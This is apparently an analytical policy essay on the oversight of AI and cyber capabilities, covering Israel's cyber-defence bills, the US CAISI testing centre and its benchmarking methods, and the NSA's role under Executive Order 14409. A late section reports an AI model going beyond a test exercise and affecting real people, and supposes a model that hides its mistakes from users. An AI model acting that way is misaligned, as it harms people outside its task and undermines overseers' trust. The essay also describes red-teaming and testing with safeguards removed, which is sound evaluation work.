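In the meantime the directorate worked under cabinet resolutions and narrower laws. Ben Shushan reports in *Israel cyber directorate, Shin Bet given power to fight cyberattacks* that emergency regulations allowed the directorate and the Shin Bet to tell digital service and storage companies how to handle major attacks. The Knesset also passed a temporary law on such companies, due to expire on 31 January 2027.

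The Israeli government published its third attempt at a permanent law in January 2026, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026). In May it published a formal bill, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), whose design differs considerably from that of 2018.

| Issue | 2018 draft | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises essential organisations | Mainly the directorate | Mostly the ministry for each sector, with professional guidance from the directorate |
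| Acting on a company's network | The directorate, with consent or a warrant, except in a 24-hour emergency | The authorities in certain severe attacks |
| The Shin Bet | Can take over the directorate's powers in cases of terrorism or espionage | Keeps its existing powers and oversees the prime minister's office and Foreign Ministry |
| The army and the Mossad | Keep their existing powers | Exempt |
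| Oversight | Internal and partly independent bodies | Includes annual secret reports to ministers and a Knesset committee |

The government had considered giving the directorate all the powers, but decided that ministries knew their own sectors better. It also admitted that ministries differed widely in the money and skill they put into cyber defence. An energy official supervising a power company would therefore often need the directorate's help to judge the company's defences.

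The Knesset approved the bill on its first reading on 8 June 2026, as Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026) reports. The bill would require every organisation to take reasonable precautions, and most violations would carry a fine of 640,000 Israeli shekels. The vote was unanimous, according to i24NEWS's *Israel adopts a cybersecurity law in its first reading*. The bill exempts every agency that objected in 2017, which probably made agreement easier.

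The bill needed two more readings. The Jerusalem Post reported that the war with Iran had delayed it and that, with elections due in October, the Knesset was unlikely to finish it before 2027. The newspaper's *Knesset legislative blitz* highlighted four major laws from the final session before the election, and this bill wasn't one of them. Once a bill has passed its first reading, a new Knesset can take it up without starting again.

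The day after the vote, the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, published a critical report on the country's cyber readiness. According to Walla's *רשלנות תחת אש* (2026), the report found that the cabinet had held no dedicated discussions of the subject for about a decade. During that time the cyber body reported directly to the prime minister, not through an intelligence agency. Moving expertise closer to elected leaders doesn't help much if they don't ask about it. The bill's annual report would inform ministers once a year, but the bill forbids anyone to publish it, so voters would still depend on the comptroller for information.

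### What separation costs

Critics of separation worry that defenders who never attack anyone will misjudge what attackers can do. The NSA hackers who wanted to disclose especially dangerous flaws are evidence for this. But ANSSI's staff learn about real attacks by helping victims. AISI is also outside the intelligence agencies, and it measured the hacking ability of Mythos, though it could ask GCHQ's experts for help.

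Israel's army offers some evidence, from people who know the work well, against combining network defense with spying and attack. In 2015 its chief of staff decided to create a single cyber command. Until then the telecommunications branch had defended the army's networks, while the signals-intelligence unit spied on and attacked foreign ones. By early 2017 the army had dropped the plan, reportedly because it feared harming its intelligence and offensive work.

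Separation from the intelligence services probably reduces a body's access to secrets more than its skill. The 2015 resolution told the Israeli authority to gather and analyse intelligence on cyber threats, but much of that intelligence belonged to agencies that resented the authority. Chachko warned in 2017 that these agencies could make the authority's work very difficult by refusing to cooperate. Two days after the letter became public, Netanyahu's office announced that the authority had stopped an attack on 120 Israeli targets. The timing was convenient and the office had an interest in praising its own creation, but the announcement suggests that the authority could still do its job. ANSSI may find access easier because the SGDSN already deals with the intelligence services every day, which is one advantage of having a defence secretariat in charge.

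The two countries' cyber agencies also differ in their legal basis. French law lets ANSSI set binding rules for operators of vital services and, in some circumstances, place detection equipment on telecoms networks under the telecoms regulator's supervision. Israel's directorate has operated for years with a much weaker legal basis. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, credits it with "self-restraint", according to The Times of Israel's *Why is Israel’s new proposed cybersecurity law raising hackles?*. But she warned that the January draft would have let it monitor all internet traffic.

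Companies seem to care about these powers at least as much as about who employs the staff. Google and local businesses criticised the 2018 Israeli draft, and critics worried that the government would enter company networks and pass on information about their weaknesses. The draft barred the directorate from using what it collected for police work or general intelligence, but it let the Shin Bet take the directorate's place in some cases, so a company couldn't be sure which agency it would deal with. A civilian AI institute would face the same suspicion if an intelligence agency could take over its tests. In France, ANSSI (2026) says that its offices at sites such as Campus Cyber, a shared security centre near Paris, make partnerships with companies easier. That is plausible, but it is ANSSI's own view and weak evidence on whether an American AI developer would hand over an unreleased model.

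AI may soon test how quickly a separate body can act. In September 2026 the Israeli directorate warned that autonomous AI tools could already carry out almost an entire cyberattack on their own and spread through an organisation's network within seconds. It was setting up a national intervention unit and a laboratory for new threats, according to *27 שניות לפריצה מלאה* (Kahan, 2026). Such a unit would need to know in advance whose networks it may enter and when it must wait for the Shin Bet. Israel has been trying to settle these questions in law since before the 2017 letter.

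## The United States: a civilian AI testing centre and its loss of independence

Congress has funded CAISI, the US civilian centre that tests AI models, but has never written the centre's duties into law, whereas Israel has spent years trying to give its civilian cyber agency a firm legal basis. The lack of a statute left the US executive free to rename CAISI twice, replace its director and restrict what it published. The evidence points to political appointees rather than the NSA as the source of CAISI's troubles in 2026, although CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards institute that had earlier deferred to the NSA over a suspect random-number generator.

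### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions. It worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign allies on ways to measure risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

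Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. That role may make it slow to embarrass industry, but Lutnick also told it to make sure commercial models stayed secure, and it kept testing them.

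Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump later ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unlike the first renaming, which announced a change of purpose, this one seems to have been about vocabulary.

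### Borrowing experts from the security agencies

A standards institute has no reason to employ people who design warheads or break into foreign networks, so in November 2024 the centre set up the taskforce mentioned earlier, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its founding members ranged from the NSA to the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

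The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members help design tests, assess risks together and run red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Their staff can also join the centre's own evaluations.

This arrangement was close to the reverse of the minister's problem at the start. The security agencies lent their knowledge to a civilian chair, who had her own machine-learning experts and could see the whole test. But she couldn't order the NSA to lend its best people or to share everything they knew. Executive Order 14409 later limited NIST to a consultative role in the main cyber benchmark.

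Some of this work has to happen in classified settings. A good question about warhead design may be secret, and so may the correct answer. Testers would then have to run the model on a secure system, and only people with clearances could read its output. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre would test models this way. NIST said only that the agreements with developers "support" classified testing, which leaves open how much takes place.

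### What the developers agreed to

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

All the agreements are voluntary, and they let the centre test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses every request to hack something would score zero on a hacking test, which would show that the safeguards worked on those requests but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

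By the time of the announcement the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The public has seen few of the results. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements, without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST had already sent the announcement out by email.

The centre did this work with little money. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says that AISI has almost six times as much. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, of about $80 million and a little under $90 million. The Associated Press figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan covers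 only two years.

AISI also has more than three times the staff, so by Transformer's figures it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. It can spend the extra money on higher pay or computing power.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows what the centre could do when it published its findings. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so the centre could run it on rented processors without an agreement with the company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives results on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows results on seven of these benchmarks for DeepSeek's model and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

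| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
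| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with some ability and each task as a question with some difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

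A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into ratings like those of chess players. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

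DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the centre said that DeepSeek was eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The figures differ mostly because the two sides used different tests. On public science and mathematics questions, DeepSeek V4 was within a few points of the American models and sometimes ahead of Opus 4.6. On the two tests whose questions the centre described as not public, it was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5.

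One explanation is that models do better on public questions because those questions were in their training data. Another is that the mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the models, which all scored at least 90%. Either would make the private tests more informative.

The "eight months" also depends on the centre's decision to weight its five fields equally, so that hacking counted no more than mathematics. In July NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model level with an American one from December 2025 overall, but level with one from February 2026 at hacking. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the hacking comparison matters more.

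The Commerce Department promotes American business, so it had an interest in a finding that China was behind. Outsiders can use the report to check in several ways whether that interest affected the result. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores, gave each model the same budget on each test, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the advanced science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It also acknowledged that its scores for fixing bugs tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of how it sets up the models.

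The centre also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American rival on price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. In September 2025 it had found that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more and performed worse than American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The change was unwelcome news for American companies, and the centre's decision to report it suggests that it did not exist only to flatter them.

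### A director for four days

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Transformer says that the White House removed him four days in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, but it names no source for this. Mitchell, the White House correspondent of the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

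The government was already hostile to Anthropic. Earlier that year it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A more reasonable objection to Burns was that he would have been judging the models of two former employers. But most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so a government that ruled them all out would have few candidates left.

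The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, cites two unnamed sources for the resignation but gives no reason for it. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the centre for the time being, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported the same. In November Raman was still doing both jobs.

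### The June instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says that one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

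The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". According to the Journal's sources, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought that the order had simply given the centre's work to a new group.

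Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and agreed that the government had to protect critical systems. He asked the two men to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He appealed mainly to American competitiveness, arguing that public tests help American developers improve and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

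Budd cited only the Journal's story as a source for the halt. The Computer Security Act of 1987 required a president who rejected one of NIST's security standards to tell Congress. No such law covered the centre's reports, so nobody had to tell Congress that the reports had stopped, or why. The Associated Press says Congress began asking in August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator was asking in June.

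The centre has continued to publish some work, although the Associated Press says it "has stopped publishing its research". It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, six days later. NIST's list of announcements also includes later work on GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't otherwise do. So the halt seems to have applied mainly to findings about American models.

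The Kimi K3 assessment shows how this worked. Both institutes tested how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't name those American models in its discussion of the results, although the centre had named GPT-5.5 when it published that model's hacking score in May. The assessment also reports that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the centre evidently still had good access to them.

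The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the centre had said little about the results of its dozens of tests of American models even when it was free to speak. NIST's list includes a joint test with Britain before a model's release in late 2024, but most of the centre's published evaluations since then have been of Chinese models.

A short pause in publishing would have been reasonable on security grounds. A report that describes a weakness in a model's safeguards could help an attacker who reads it before the developer has fixed the problem, and public scores might reveal something about the classified benchmark. But nobody can learn to hack from an overall hacking score, and AISI had published its main finding about Mythos in April. The centre also kept publishing results on how well Chinese models could hack, though anyone can download those models and remove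 their safeguards. If the worry was that criminals would learn which model to use, those results were the riskier ones to publish. The pattern fits a wish to spare American companies at least as well as a fear of attackers, though nobody has shown that sparing them was the motive.

During a dispute over export controls that summer, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reports. That may well be true, but readers had only Anthropic's word for it, because the researchers were under instructions not to publish.

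### Moving officials towards the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official had told The Information that the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

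If the Commerce official was right, the invitation came before the halt. In that case, Cairncross had some standing to instruct the centre in June, and Lutnick had begun to share control of it before the White House asked for its staff.

The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November sounds looser than a formal move. The sources were all anonymous, but they included both serving and former officials, and their accounts are consistent enough to make some shift towards the White House likely. It is unclear whether any staff have moved. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre, the White House replied with a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force.

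The administration had a fair point about coordination. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that June. Transformer counted seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of them from the centre. Testers who work close to decision-makers have a better chance of being heard. AISI benefited from that kind of access when its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister.

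Critics worry about how unfavourable findings will be handled. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these posts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's findings. But the best way to detect an alteration would be to compare the findings with officials' accounts of them, and outsiders can't do that for results they never see. An informal arrangement makes alterations even harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for a committee to request.

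### Civilians gave the order

Every official named in these accounts is a civilian who serves an elected president, so by Kohn's definition the June instruction was normal civilian control. The NSA might have welcomed the instruction, since a public result from a civilian centre could contradict one of the NSA's classified results. The agency had also helped to sideline NIST's predecessor in 1984. But none of the reporting names the NSA as a source of the instruction, and Budd, who praised the agency, sent his complaint to two civilians in the White House.

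The centre was already outside the intelligence services, where France and Israel also put their cyber agencies, but this did not prevent the halt. Its expertise didn't protect it either, because the staff who could explain exactly what GPT-5.5 had done in a test worked for people who could tell them not to explain it.

Civilian officials have also become harder to distinguish from intelligence officials. In October Trump made Jay Clayton his "AI czar" to coordinate the federal government's AI work. Clayton is a civilian appointee, like Kratsios and Cairncross, but he is also the director of national intelligence.

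## The NSA as judge of frontier models: Executive Order 14409

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, the job of deciding which AI models the US government treats as unusually capable of hacking. The Commerce Department's testing centre had chaired the TRAINS taskforce, to which the NSA lent experts. Under the order, Commerce is not among the bodies that Rudd has to consult about his decision.

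### The terms of section 3

The order gave three bodies 60 days to design the system: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence secretary) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect government networks. They had to consult Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and NIST. The NSA was the only intelligence agency among these six.

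Clause (a) required the designers to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The text published by the White House then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes he does both.

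Before deciding, Rudd must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials, but he doesn't need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Budd understood this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share them, so a company may never learn its own model's score.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's access comes before the release to these partners, who might be power companies or banks, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

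An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Covered status is partly a warning, but a model that is good at finding flaws can also help the people who have to fix them. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

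Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The clause does not limit the government's other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. The order also includes standard wording that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought the NSA had labelled its model wrongly would have to challenge the label under some other law.

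### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company has built a closed model called Heron, which it wants to offer to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. In August it asks the government whether Heron is covered. The NSA runs the classified tests, and Rudd decides, after consulting the other officials, that Heron is covered. The company hands Heron over on 1 September, which gives the government its 30 days.

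| Step | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| The company asks whether Heron is covered | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| The NSA tests how well Heron can hack | That a benchmark exists, but not the tasks, the score or how hard the testers pushed the model |
| Rudd decides that Heron is covered | Whom he had to consult, but not what they advised or what he decided |
| The government examines Heron | The 30-day limit, and some security rules that leaked to the press |
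| Officials and the company choose trusted partners | No criteria and no official list, though a partner might announce its own access |
| Officials ask for changes or a delay | Nothing, unless the company or an anonymous source reveals it |
| The company releases Heron | The date, and whatever the company decides to publish |

If Heron came out on 1 November as planned, an outsider couldn't tell whether the NSA had found it harmless, found it dangerous and been overruled, or never seen it. A delay would be just as hard to interpret, since companies also delay models for commercial reasons.

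The company would know more, but perhaps not enough to contest the result. If the threshold were 50 out of 100 and Heron scored 52, the company might want to show that three of the tasks were badly designed, but it couldn't do that without seeing them. Members of Congress with clearances could ask for the tasks, but the order doesn't require anyone to report to Congress.

### The unpublished August framework

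The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Many observers expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, so the companies most likely to be affected helped shape rules that the public couldn't see. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia can also see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

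Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes the test more narrowly, as state-of-the-art skill in cybersecurity and hacking. A closed model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might be covered under the first description but not the second.

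Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover SpaceX or Meta. They also warned that a company and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The logs could help an auditor, if the government let one see them. Several officials would take part in the review, rather than a single agency, so the NSA may have less control over it than over the decision that a model is covered.

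Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models is more realistic, because early versions can behave differently from the finished product, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months before planning any release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants companies to disclose their most capable systems at any stage of development.

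The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This looks backwards on security grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, but nobody can recall published weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models. The economic case for leaving them out is stronger, since American developers of open models compete with free Chinese ones. The security risk from leaving them out is also smaller while open models trail the best closed ones, as CAISI found DeepSeek's did, though a model eight months behind the frontier may still be good at hacking.

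Officials told companies in August that they were considering including open models in the framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. The question of sharing had already caused the dispute over Britain's access.

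The secrecy also affects competition. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. A start-up can't plan for a month of government review if it doesn't know the threshold, and a security firm can't apply to become a trusted partner without knowing the criteria. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, September 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over the testing arrangements.

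Trump then changed who was in charge of AI policy. In October he put Clayton at the head of the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance's membership gives an elected official other than the president a formal part in AI policy. It isn't publicly known whether the force reviews individual models or can overrule Rudd.

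### Is it a licence in practice?

Critics on the left and right argue that the government has created a licence and called it voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) makes this argument from the right. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* admits that no single step created a licence but argues that the steps together amount to one. The order supplied a standard and an examiner. The export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that released a model the government considered dangerous. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

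A company can feel pressure to undergo the review without being threatened. If, for example, a month's delay would cost it $50 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $2 billion, skipping the review makes sense only when it raises the chance of a forced withdrawal by less than 2.5 percentage points. If Sacks is right that the review causes no delay, there is even less reason to skip it. Executives told The Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

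Pressure can also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that voluntary schemes tend to become a standard of care once most of an industry joins. If a customer lost money because of a model that hadn't been reviewed, a court might ask why its developer skipped the review when its rivals didn't.

No law compels developers to take part, and those that decline pay no fine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses the order's clause against licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that to require permits, the government would have needed to cite an existing law, which the order doesn't do, or get a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without either. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that major developers might decline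 and leave gaps.

Breaking Defense quotes a narrower point from Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right, since the NSA could test a model after its release without the developer's help. But under the order alone, the label has few consequences for a company that declines the program, so it matters mainly because other officials might act on it.

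The most serious evidence that the system is a licence in practice came in December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or his sources, and no other outlet is known to have corroborated the rejections. If he is right, the system is hard to call voluntary, because the government is rejecting products as a licensing authority would.

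His account also leaves open whether the NSA rejected the models itself or advised the White House to reject them. This difference matters more for civilian control than whether the word "licence" applies. If the president's staff read the NSA's findings and made the decision, civilians were in control, although the public couldn't judge what they did. But if Rudd's advice decided the outcome because nobody else could assess it, the staff were in much the same position as the minister who receives a classified test she can't read.

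An actual licensing law might protect companies better, because it would normally include published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, which a voluntary arrangement doesn't have to provide. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves the other out. The centre opposes Trump on most things, but it concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, so its objection is largely to the lack of rules.

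### Why choose the NSA?

The best argument for the NSA is that its staff break into well-defended networks for a living, so they can judge what a hacking score means in practice. VandeHei says no other federal agency has the technical skill and staff to red-team top models. That is an exaggeration, because CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations with far fewer people. But unlike the NSA, CAISI doesn't run intrusions against foreign governments.

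The NSA also knows what attackers can already do. Suppose Heron can break into a hospital's network in an hour. Releasing it adds less danger if criminal gangs have been using the same method for a year than if only two governments know the method. A civilian tester might give Heron the same score in both cases, but the NSA could have intercepted evidence of which one is true.

The NSA's secure facilities also matter, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without any safeguards. But the Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems creates another target. The NSA can lose secrets too, as it did with its EternalBlue hacking tool.

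The NSA's codebreaking knowledge became relevant late in 2026. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. On 2 December the NSA said publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

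Few civilian officials could have judged how serious those discoveries were. The warning also counts against the suspicion that the NSA would keep any weakness secret to read other people's messages. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. But it is only modest evidence of good faith, because the companies already knew of the weaknesses and officials feared that China might steal the work, so silence would have been risky for the NSA too.

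The request to pause also went beyond the order. The order's 30-day period concerns access to finished or nearly finished models, but officials were asking companies to stop a line of research.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". Nobody outside the process could catch a mistake in the benchmark. Ropes & Gray adds that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

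The threshold is easier to move when the same official sets and applies it. Suppose the NSA has set it at 50, and a model from a company the agency depends on scores 51. Raising the threshold to 55 would put that model below it, and there might be a defensible technical reason for the change. If one official set the threshold and another applied it, they would at least have to discuss the change. With Rudd doing both, there might be no record of it outside the NSA.

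Many regulators both write rules and apply them, so combining the two roles can't be wrong in itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both for reactors, but it publishes most of its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's dual role is more troubling because outsiders can't compare its decisions with its standard.

The officials Rudd must consult could provide a check if they understood the results. CISA has its own cybersecurity staff, so its director is probably the best placed to disagree. Cairncross and Kratsios would need someone to explain the tests. CAISI's staff could do that, and the reported plan to move some of them to the White House might help, but the order doesn't give them the right to see Rudd's evidence. The federation would add outside assessors, a proposal discussed in a later section.

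Congress undid a similar concentration of power in the 1980s, when the Computer Security Act took authority over security standards for unclassified government computers back from the NSA. Trump's order doesn't break that law, because a threshold for AI models isn't a security standard for federal computers. But the order again lets an intelligence agency judge technology that civilians make and use.

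### What a hacking test leaves out

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order has no test for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers or users don't want. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus on cyber capability as part of a shift in American policy from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting models from attack.

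A hacking score shows what a model can do when asked to hack, but not what it will do unasked. When AISI tested Mythos 5, for example, the model went beyond the exercise in some runs and affected real people. A benchmark that recorded only the number of tasks solved could have missed this, or even counted those runs as successes.

The omission also affects which models are covered. A model that was poor at hacking but good at hiding its mistakes from its users would never become a covered model, so the 30-day examination wouldn't apply to it. NSA testers might notice misbehaviour in a model that did qualify, but the order doesn't direct them to look for it.

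Starting with hacking is defensible. Designers who had only 60 days could build one narrow test better than five broad ones. A model that hacks well can also do more damage if it is misaligned. Hacking ability is easier to measure, too, since a model either gets into a system or doesn't. CAISI's separate agreements with developers cover some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. But a government that tests only for hacking may come to treat a low hacking score as proof that a model is safe.

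### The agency as customer

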